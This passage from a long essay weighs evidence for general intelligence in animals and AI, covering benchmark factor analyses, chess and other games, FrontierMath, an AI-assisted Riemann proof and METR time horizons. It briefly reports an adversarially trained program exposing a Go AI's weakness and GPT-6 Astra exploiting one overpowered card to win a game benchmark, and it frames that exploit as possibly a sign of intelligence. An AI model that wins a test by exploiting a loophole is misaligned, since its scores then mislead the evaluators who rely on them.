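Ilić and Gignac report that researchers have found general factors in orangutans, dogs and deer, and Krakauer adds mice. In a 2017 review of such evidence, Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik judged the studies of rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence, but warned that researchers still had to check whether the statistical factor measured it.

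Some commentaries published with the review were more sceptical. Jayden van Horik and Stephen Lea asked whether simple associative learning, such as connecting a colour with food, could explain performance on many of the tests. Franck Ramus argued that general intelligence emerges from other properties of the mind, so it needs no separate evolutionary explanation. Motivation could also affect the results, since a bold or hungry animal may do better on every test that offers food.

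Correlations between animals' scores on different tests also seem to be weak. Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 of them in 2020 and found an average of about 0.19, far below the human figure. With five tests, that average would give a first component explaining about 35 per cent of the variance, compared with 20 per cent for unrelated tests. Herrmann and colleagues found no general factor in individual differences among either the toddlers or the chimpanzees they tested.

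If the factor in dogs is real, it is a problem for the view that *g* makes human intelligence general. Dogs can't learn algebra or learn to navigate from a map, so a species could have a positive manifold without anything like the human range of abilities.

### AI models as test-takers

Ilić and Gignac applied the same methods to language models. They collected scores from March 2024 for 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. The 12 tests covered subjects such as school mathematics, history, health and everyday reasoning. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance.

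These figures are higher than the human ones, partly because the tests were more reliable, since a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. The tests were also less varied than a human test battery, since all of them used text and none measured spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflected intelligence or only achievement, meaning knowledge and skill gained in training.

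More recent studies have found a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. It treats this partly as a fault of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

Krakauer looked at how the pattern changed over time. On five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, coding and advanced science, the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance among 19 models. Krakauer then left out the science benchmark and analysed each period separately:

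| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as some developers began building models that reason at length before answering. However, the last figure is based on only four models. In Krakauer's simulations with seven models, unrelated benchmarks produced a first component of at least 64 per cent about one time in twenty, and with four models this would happen more often. Krakauer accepts that the data do not confirm a second factor. Scores near the maximum could also have weakened the correlations, because when every model gets almost everything right, the remaining differences come mostly from slips.

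### Why AI scores rise together

Release date is one possible cause of these correlations. Suppose the best models of four successive years score 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent in both law and coding. The two scores would correlate perfectly, even if separate teams improved the two skills by unrelated methods. Shoe size and vocabulary similarly correlate among children of different ages because both increase with age.

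Spearman had a similar problem with age. In one of his groups, people with sharper senses seemed less intelligent, with a correlation of −0.39. When he removed the effect of age, the correlation became +0.41. The group was too small to support a firm conclusion, but the result shows that age can reverse a correlation.

To remove the effect of release date, Krakauer measured how far each model was above or below the trend for its date. This reduced the first component's share of the variance on the five benchmarks from 90 to 77 per cent, and all the correlations remained positive. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations (a model run at several effort settings counts more than once) on 12 benchmarks from July 2026. Adjusting for date lowered the main factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but the margin of error for this change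 ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

Release date probably explains some of the pattern, but these adjustments can't show exactly how much. If models had a common ability that improved each year, adjusting for date would also remove much of that improvement.

Model size is another likely cause. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such analyses is largely a proxy for model size. Zhu reports that when Kearns removed the effect of size from one set of benchmark scores, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size might improve many abilities without being an ability itself, just as a bigger budget may improve a school's results in sport, music and mathematics.

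Shared training data could have a similar effect. Developers train most language models on overlapping collections of internet text, which include law, medicine, history and computer code. A model that has learned more from this text will tend to do better in all these subjects. The correlations would come from differences in how much each model had learned, because text that every model had learned equally well could not explain why some score higher than others.

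Developers also know which benchmarks their customers and competitors watch, and can work on all of them at once. A company with more money and staff can raise its scores in mathematics, coding and science together, even if each improvement requires different training.

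## Games as tests of general intelligence

Researchers need scores from many tests to find a common factor. For much of the twentieth century, though, many people in AI hoped that a single difficult game, usually chess, would be a sufficient test of general intelligence.

### Chess before and after Deep Blue

Chess has short rules, a clear result and no element of luck. Good players seem to plan, remember and guess what their opponents intend, and these skills are useful outside chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon wrote that a machine that played skilfully would force people either to accept that machines can think or to narrow their idea of thinking. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin et al., 2025) notes that chess is often called the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed for experiments.

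In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no chess-only program would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could would have general intelligence, and might refuse a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis recalls in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that this seemed far-fetched even in 1979.

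Deep Blue proved the forecast wrong in 1997, when it beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. The program won mainly by search. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so the next two moves by each player can go about 810,000 ways. Deep Blue could examine up to 200 million positions a second. It scored the positions it reached using features such as the number of pieces and the safety of the king. Then it chose the move that led to the best score, assuming that its opponent always made the best reply.

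Davis observes that Deep Blue could not answer elementary questions about chess, such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

Hofstadter had assumed that because people use general abilities to play chess well, any good player must have them. Deep Blue showed this does not follow. Roitblat (2025) explains in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that programmers had reduced chess to searching a tree of moves, a much simpler problem that computers already had methods for.

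Roitblat argues more broadly that a correct solution does not reveal the method behind it. Suppose someone cuts two opposite corners off a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. A person might notice that each domino covers one black and one white square, while the missing corners are the same colour, so the task is impossible. Both methods give the right answer, but only the second gives it immediately for a much bigger board too.

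Even among people, chess skill only modestly predicts other abilities. In 2016, Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues combined earlier studies and found that chess skill correlated at about 0.24 with reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

Davis, writing after Kasparov won an earlier match in 1996, credits the victory to Kasparov's ability to step back from the game and work out where the program was weak. This ability was not enough to win a year later, but Davis had allowed for that possibility, arguing that a reasoner who can step back would still be far more adaptable outside chess than a program that can't.

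### One method for several games

Go was harder for computers than chess because it has far more legal moves and its positions are difficult to score by simple rules. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. It used neural networks to suggest promising moves and judge positions, and it learned from human games and then by playing against itself. Shevlin and colleagues conclude that neither chess nor Go requires general intelligence, since AlphaGo could not apply what it had learned to anything else.

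DeepMind's next programs had a stronger claim to generality. AlphaZero (2018) learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by the same method, starting from only the rules. MuZero (2019) learned these games and 57 Atari video games without being told how each move would change the position, so it had to learn to predict this.

DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game. A network that had mastered chess could not play Go, and the program had to start from scratch to learn it. The learning method was fairly general, but each trained network was narrow. A person can learn to play both games and may notice ideas that apply to both.

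The method also depended on features that games have and many other activities lack. Roitblat calls chess and Go well-structured problems because they have a definite goal, a known position and a fixed set of moves. A program can therefore play millions of practice games and get an immediate result from each. A town trying to reduce loneliness can't practise this way, and first has to decide what would count as success.

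### Whether Magnus Carlsen is good at chess

Goldfeder and colleagues use chess to argue that human learning is not general. Their example of how far people can adapt to the game is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest human player. The best computers play far better than he does, and writing a program that can beat him is no longer particularly difficult. They conclude that Carlsen is good only by human standards and that people are bad at chess, so the human ability to adapt is not general.

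The gap between Carlsen and computers is certainly large. Chess players measure strength by Elo ratings, which predict results by this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

In chess, a win counts as 1 point and a draw as ½. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about 9 points in 100 games. Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and the best programs are rated about 3600 on separate lists. Ratings from the two lists are not strictly comparable, but with a gap of 700 rating points, Carlsen would be expected to score fewer than 2 points in 100 games.

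Elo ratings measure chess players only against one another. If every player became worse by the same amount, the ratings would not change. Calling Carlsen bad at chess because programs beat him is also a relative judgement, made against programs instead of people. By the same reasoning, today's best program will be bad at chess once someone writes a better one.

A highly rated program can also have serious weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player, beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games. He slowly surrounded its stones in a large loop, a tactic that researchers had discovered by training another program to look for flaws. The losing program was still far stronger than any person against ordinary play.

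An absolute measure would compare players with perfect play. This is possible in draughts, because computer scientists proved in 2007 that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. In chess, they have worked out perfect play only for positions with seven pieces or fewer. For other positions, researchers use a strong program as a substitute. Kolasani and colleagues, for example, count how often a player chooses the move that the program Stockfish rates highest, and call a move a blunder if it cuts the chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points.

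Goldfeder and colleagues are right that human chess has limits that were hard to see before computers, since even Carlsen would fall short of perfect play. But how well a player plays one game is separate from how many different things the player can do, just as a calculator's skill at arithmetic is separate from its range of abilities. A club player who loses to a chess program, a Go program and a poker program can play all three games, while each program can play only one.

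Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that a field should count only if people can reach a high level in it. The conclusion then depends on what counts as high. Most people can reach a high level if that means learning the rules, making plans and usually beating a beginner. But if it means matching the best player in existence, human intelligence became less general in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, even though people's mental abilities had not changed.

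Losing to machines is therefore not in itself evidence that human intelligence is narrow. A single machine that beat people at every game they could learn would be more relevant. It would be at least as versatile as people at games, but people would still be able to play as many games as before. If people also turned out to be far from perfect in most other fields where their performance could be checked, their intelligence would be broad but not very deep.

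Hassabis's reply that people invented chess is a better argument for human breadth than how well they play it, because designing a game is a different kind of activity from choosing moves in one. But chess, like the Apollo programme, is the work of many people. It developed over about a thousand years in India, Persia and Europe, and the queen got its modern powers only in the fifteenth century. The games that survive, like occupations, are also ones that suit people, so skill at them is a poor guide to how people would do at problems they did not choose.

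### Scoring Atari games against people

Video games have points instead of ratings, and 500 points may be excellent in one game and terrible in another. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind compared results on 49 Atari games by using a common scale:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "agent" is the program's score, "random" is the average score from pressing buttons at random, and "human" is the average score of a professional games tester. A program that matches random play gets 0 per cent, and one that matches the tester gets 100 per cent. DeepMind's program, DQN, scored above 75 per cent on 29 of the 49 games.

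The tester had practised each game for only about two hours, and each round lasted at most five minutes. In 2019 Marin Toromanoff, Emilie Wirbel and Fabien Moutarde replaced the tester's scores with human world records and removed the time limit on the programs. An invented example shows how much the change of comparison can matter:

| Game | Random | Tester | World record | Agent | Agent against tester | Agent against record |
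|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 1,200 | 50,200 | 1,700 | 150% | 3% |
| B | 100 | 110 | 1,100 | 160 | 600% | 6% |
| C | 0 | 4,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | | | | 250% | 3% |

This agent's average against the tester suggests superhuman ability, but most of that average comes from game B. The tester barely did better than random play there, so a gain of 60 points became 600 per cent. The agent failed completely at game C, and it is far below the world record in every game.

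Toromanoff and colleagues found a similar reversal with real programs. Programs that others had described as superhuman scored far below the world record in most games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where players collect keys and avoid traps, the tester averaged about 4,400 points and the record was over 1.2 million. MuZero scored zero there, even though its average human-normalised score over all 57 games was about 5,000 per cent. In 2020 another DeepMind program, Agent57, became the first to beat the standard human score in all 57 games, but that standard still came from testers, not record holders.

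### General-purpose models at chess

Large language models have almost the opposite abilities to Deep Blue. They can explain checkmate and discuss poetry, as Hofstadter imagined, but in 2025 most of them played chess badly. Kolasani and colleagues tested more than 50 models against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Before each move, the models could ask to see the board and a list of legal moves. Models without special training in step-by-step reasoning won fewer than 1 per cent of their games on average, and lost 72 per cent because they failed to follow instructions, for example by repeatedly attempting invalid moves. Reasoning models won 45 per cent. OpenAI's o3 won all 30 of its games at its medium reasoning setting, but at its low setting, against a proper chess program, it earned an Elo rating of only about 758, slightly above the average on the website Chess.com.

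The set-up makes a big difference. Chessdom (2025) reports that the organisers of another competition, Kaggle Game Arena, estimated o3's human rating at 1686. The models there received the game as text and had no tools or checks on their moves. The two estimates are more than 900 points apart, although the opponents and possibly the amount of reasoning differed too. Kolasani and colleagues also found that results varied widely with the wording and format of the conversation.

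Training on chess can matter more than general ability. o3 plays like an amateur despite its wide abilities. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites an estimated rating of about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model much less capable than o3 at most other things, and describes a language model trained on chess that reached an estimated 2630, higher than most grandmasters. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) brought a small general model close to the level of much larger reasoning models by training it further on chess. Deep Blue had already shown that a program can play superb chess without general ability.

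New chess puzzles make it harder for models to rely on remembered positions. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, contains 100 generated positions that each have a single best move according to Stockfish. When it was published in December 2025, every leading model had solved fewer than 40 per cent. Five human players, rated from 1700 to 2400, each tried about 20 puzzles. The best two solved 75 per cent and the others between 40 and 50 per cent. One of the best two was rated 2035 and did better than a player rated 2265, so the samples were too small to rank individuals reliably. The best models seem to have done a little worse than the weakest of these five people, but all five were strong players, and an average adult would have solved far fewer puzzles.

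Kelly (2026), a product manager at Google DeepMind, reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Kaggle's chess table in February 2026, well ahead of the previous generation. Kelly says that language models play more like people do, relying on pattern recognition instead of searching millions of positions. The competition has since added poker, where players can't see all the cards, and Werewolf, where they must work out from conversation who is lying.

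### Unfamiliar commercial games

General-purpose models have recently made rapid progress at games that their developers probably did not train them to play. One example is Slay the Spire, a video game in which the player builds a deck of cards and fights a series of monsters. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Chen 2026) reports that the best models won more than 90 per cent of games on the easiest setting and up to 20 per cent on the hardest. Six months earlier, the best models struggled to win at all (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

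A specialist program can still do much better. *Amber Eye*, by the developer 8e9f, describes a program that taught itself Slay the Spire on a desktop computer using methods like AlphaZero's. It won 90 of 100 games at a very hard setting, though not necessarily the one Epoch AI used. But the program can't play anything else, and it had practised for about 13.8 million games, which would take a person nearly 1,600 years at one game an hour without stopping.

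Slay the Spire is popular, so models may have been trained on a lot of advice about it. Epoch AI therefore also tested them on Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) explains that the game uses cards and needs little spatial reasoning, so poor vision could not be the main reason for failure. Models received the rules and could keep notes from one playthrough to the next. In July 2026, they did not improve over as many as 30 playthroughs, and they completed far fewer of the 21 objectives than an experienced person, who completed 20.

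Their main tactical weakness was fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck. When the deck runs out, the day ends. The expert took about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, random play took 3.5, and two of the leading models took 2.1. The formula for Atari scores also works here:

(2.1 − 3.5) / (0.6 − 3.5) = 48%

But the same results look worse if one counts how many rounds a day lasts. The expert got about 15 rounds, random play 5.3 and the models 7.7:

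(7.7 − 5.3) / (15 − 5.3) = 25%

The models scored halfway from random play to the expert on one measure and only a quarter of the way on the other. A human-normalised score therefore depends on the unit as well as the people used for comparison.

Epoch AI then recruited a larger comparison group. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that 15 people from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators started the experiment, and 13 stayed in it. Participants could spend up to 60 hours on the game and earned a bonus for high scores. The best of them completed all 21 objectives. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored above the median person on average, and leading models sometimes matched the best person. Because the group was small and paid, and some of its members already knew the game, the result doesn't show how the models compare with adults in general.

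Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported in October 2026 that Astra had achieved a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. The best human player had used the card too. Epoch AI banned it because it let players avoid most of the planning the test was meant to measure. The ban resembles what happened to chess as a test of intelligence, since in both cases a machine had found a way to win without the abilities the testers cared about. But finding an unexpected way to win can also be a sign of intelligence, and earlier models had used the same card without discovering how much it could do.

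By late 2026, some models were also improving with practice. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Epoch AI measured human and model gains differently. It compared people's last two playthroughs with their first two, which they knew would not count. For models, it compared a full run with a separate run of only two playthroughs, both of which counted. The human gains may therefore be somewhat inflated. Improvement with practice is better evidence of generality than a high score on the first attempt, which may owe a lot to training on similar games. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small unfamiliar games, also tests whether a player can work out what to do without instructions.

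## Mathematics and engineering as tests of general intelligence

Chess failed as a test of general intelligence because programmers could reduce it to searching a tree of moves. Research mathematics and engineering are harder to reduce to such a search. A mathematician stuck on a proof can invent a new definition, borrow a result from another field or try to prove something more general, and nobody can list all the options in advance. An engineer trying to stop a website from crashing may find the cause in the code, the network or the way customers use the site.

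Mathematics and engineering are new in evolutionary terms, so the ability to do them is good evidence that a person has some general intelligence. It is weaker evidence for a machine, which has no evolutionary history that would make calculus newer to it than walking. Both activities are also valuable, so a machine that could do them would matter to scientists and employers whether or not it had general intelligence.

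### The employment test

In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed a test that covers all paid work instead of one difficult field. He wanted it to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. According to the proposal, as quoted by the Foresight Institute, AI programs would have to "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and researchers could measure progress by the fraction of jobs that programs can do. Sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, housekeeping cleaner, financial examiner and computer programmer.

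A collection of separate programs, one for each job, could pass such a test even if none of them were general. Nilsson therefore argued for building systems that could be trained to do any of these jobs, as a new employee would be.

The result also depends on how one counts jobs. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes an "Economic Turing Test" proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI passes for a job if an employer hires it after a trial without knowing that it is an AI. Mann's threshold for "transformative AI" is passing for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Suppose a machine can do 60 of 100 occupations, but those 60 account for only 20 per cent of all wages. It is past the halfway mark if each occupation counts equally, but far below Mann's threshold.

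Paid jobs cover a wider range of human abilities than mathematics does, but they still include only things that people can do. A test based on jobs is better suited to showing whether a machine could replace people at work than to showing how general human intelligence is.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, run by Epoch AI. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large whole number, that is hard to guess but that a computer can check. The hardest problems, in Tier 4, are research-level.

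When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved 6 of the 48 problems, or 13 per cent. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 38 per cent for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

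OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the solutions to 28 of the original 48 problems, which might have given its models an unfair advantage. However, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of those 28 problems and 11 of the other 20. With so few problems, the difference could be chance, but leaked answers would produce a difference in the opposite direction.

Nobody has published a human baseline for Tier 4 of FrontierMath. In 2025 Epoch AI gave 23 easier problems from the benchmark to eight teams of mathematicians and strong students. The average team solved 19 per cent in four and a half hours, and the eight teams together solved 35 per cent. Mathematicians specialise, so an expert in one field may not understand a problem from another. Astra can probably solve more of Tier 4 than any one person could in a reasonable time, though this is an inference.

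### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

FrontierMath problems already have known answers when a model attempts them. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, had no known proof from 1859, when Bernhard Riemann proposed it, until November 2026. It states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. This limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value.

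On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge published a four-page note instead of a conventional paper. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis and not a subtly different one. Several programs by different developers then checked the logic. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check that found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results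 on which the main theorems depend.

Alpöge and Claude share credit for the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge describing how he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore shows what Claude could do with an expert choosing the direction, but not whether it would have found the same approach alone. It is still much stronger evidence of mathematical ability than a high test score, because no model could have learned the proof from its training data.

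Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems, but the 22 November version still relied on the Lean code for its central inequality. Finding a correct proof and explaining it are separate abilities, and only the first can be tested automatically.

### How METR measures engineering

Most engineering has no equivalent of a famous open problem, so researchers need another way to compare the difficulty of tasks. The research organisation METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) covers 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out a certain type of file from its name, took people a few seconds. One of the longest, making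 a financial program run much faster without changing what it did, took eight hours.

The people were professionals with about five years' experience on average. Kwa and colleagues averaged the times of those who succeeded, then had each AI model attempt each task about eight times. They fitted a curve to the results, which can be written as follows:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

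- t is the time that skilled people take to do the task.
- h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.
- β is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

A model with a time horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86 should succeed at 80 per cent of 24-minute tasks, 50 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of ten-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is a fifth of its 50 per cent horizon, which is typical of the models that Kwa and colleagues tested.

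A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the work it can do, not how long it runs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. In a long task, such as repairing a complicated system, each step depends on what earlier steps revealed.

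GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds, and the best model's horizon had reached about an hour by March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, which is nearly five doublings in 20 months.

### Whether human time is a sound unit

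The time a task takes depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors make repairs to METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If a repair takes a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor three hours, a model that succeeds at it half the time could have a horizon of either length. METR's figures are closer to the contractor's, since the people it times usually start without knowing the project.

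Failed human attempts also complicate the comparison. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, although some people may have just given up. A model that succeeds half the time may therefore be nearly as reliable as the people it is compared with. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that accounting for these failures would raise the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation it tested, so the rate of growth is more certain than any single horizon.

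Individual estimates can be very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. There were few very long tasks, and researchers had often guessed how long they would take people.

Even if human completion times are measured perfectly, tasks that take people equally long may not be equally hard for machines. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI struggles with some simple spatial problems that people solve quickly, yet quickly completes other tasks that would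 take people an extremely long time.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of 228 METR tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty generally rose with the time humans needed, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They also cite studies of video understanding and of a broad range of paid work, in which human time poorly predicted whether AI would succeed.

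The time a person needs to finish a task is a useful scale for software tasks like METR's, but it can't serve as a common unit for all intellectual work. METR expects AI time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. For proving the Riemann hypothesis, the human time is undefined because no person has ever done it.

### The uneven record of GPT-6 Astra

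A single model's results on different tests give a more direct view of breadth. OpenAI published these scores for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026:

| Test | Kind of task | Score | Human baseline in OpenAI's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics with checkable answers | 97.6% | None |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% | None |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4% | None |

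Percentages on different tests aren't comparable, so Astra's scores don't show that it is superhuman at mathematics and poor at office work. Its AutomationBench score would be better than that of skilled workers if they scored 30 per cent, and much worse if they scored 95 per cent. The OSWorld figure comes from a subset of tasks that work without the internet, and it includes partial credit. People completed about 72 per cent of the tasks in the original OSWorld of 2024, but version 2.0 has different tasks, so that result doesn't show that Astra is at human level.

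Skill at very hard mathematics doesn't determine how well a model does at other work. In OpenAI's results, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 87.8 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, but on AutomationBench Fable 5 scored 17.4 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored lower than both on FrontierMath Tier 4, with 73.2 per cent, but higher than Fable 5 on AutomationBench, with 26.9 per cent.

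The achievements of different systems also can't be added up as if they belonged to one. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that an unreleased OpenAI model, more capable than Astra, produced the company's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Astra helped put the solution into a form that a computer could check. No single system produced the solution, Astra's test scores and Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis.

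### Checkable and open-ended tasks

One explanation for such uneven results is that some answers are much easier to check than others. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check each attempt, such as a numerical answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research topic, because experts may disagree about the choice and its results may take years to appear. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that tasks whose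 answers are harder to check might not have improved as quickly.

METR's November 2026 update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so these weaknesses may not be permanent.

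Kwa and colleagues had found something similar in 2025. They rated tasks for "messiness", based on features such as a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

Whether the gap is growing can depend on how one measures it. Suppose a model's horizon is 60 minutes on tidy tasks and 10 minutes on messy ones, and a later model's horizons are 24 hours and 4 hours. The ratio is still six to one, but the difference has grown from 50 minutes to 20 hours.

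Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the ratio is also growing. Naam compared the 80 per cent horizons predicted from benchmark scores with data on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. The predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this difference may arise because the predictions extrapolate beyond the tasks that METR had measured well.

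The distinction also weakens part of the original case for mathematics as a test. Mathematics is open-ended in its methods, since a proof can use any valid idea. But its standard of success is fixed, as in chess, because a formal proof is either valid or not. Much of engineering has no such standard. For example, a computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but not whether the customer asked for the right program.

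### From success in one field to breadth

Among people, success in research mathematics is good evidence of many other abilities. Someone who can prove a new theorem can almost certainly follow instructions, fill in a form and notice that a meeting has been moved. Designers of tests for people take such abilities for granted. Davis explains that these tests were made to distinguish between human beings or to judge a person's fitness for something, and that they can give misleading results when a machine takes them. A machine may have the ability that a test measures without these other abilities.

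Mathematics requires some breadth. Tier 4 draws on many branches of mathematics, and a model must understand a written problem, choose a method and notice its own mistakes. Astra is clearly not a narrow program like Deep Blue, since the same model can write software and use a web browser. But its mathematics score adds evidence of depth in one field, and the evidence for its wider range comes from those other tasks.

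Training a model on a field weakens the inference further, and how much depends on the kind of training. A model that has seen the answers to a test may only be remembering them. One that has practised on thousands of similar problems may have real skill at that kind of problem but little ability to learn a different kind. OpenAI says Astra had "targeted training for professional environments", so its results on professional work partly reflect how well that training worked.

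Training matters when judging how broad a machine's abilities are. If a machine can do a job only after its developers have collected examples of that job and built a way to score them, some of the generality belongs to the developers, because they had to recognise what the machine lacked and arrange for it to learn. The need for training does not make a skill less real, since human experts such as surgeons also train, often for decades.

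The employment test has the same difficulty. Developers could train a single model to do every job on Nilsson's list, and it would then be general in the sense of having a very wide range of skills. They would still need a separate test of whether it could learn a job that appeared the following year, given the instruction and practice that a new employee gets.

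## Inferring general intelligence from human-like performance

Chess, mathematics and paid work each test only part of what people can do. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing described a test based on a written conversation in which the examiner can raise any subject. Language models have since passed it. Some philosophers and computer scientists now argue that a machine that behaves so much like an intelligent person must have general intelligence too.

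### Turing's imitation game

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. Both try to seem human, and the interrogator has to decide which one is the person. Turing thought that questions and answers could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", so the machine would have to prepare for more than a single subject.

Turing claimed less for the imitation game than people often suppose. He didn't define intelligence, and Easwaran points out on Daily Nous that the word appears only once in the paper after the title. Turing considered the question of whether machines can think too vague to discuss, and proposed the game as a replacement. He also accepted that a machine might lose because it thinks very differently from a person, so losing would not prove that it couldn't think.

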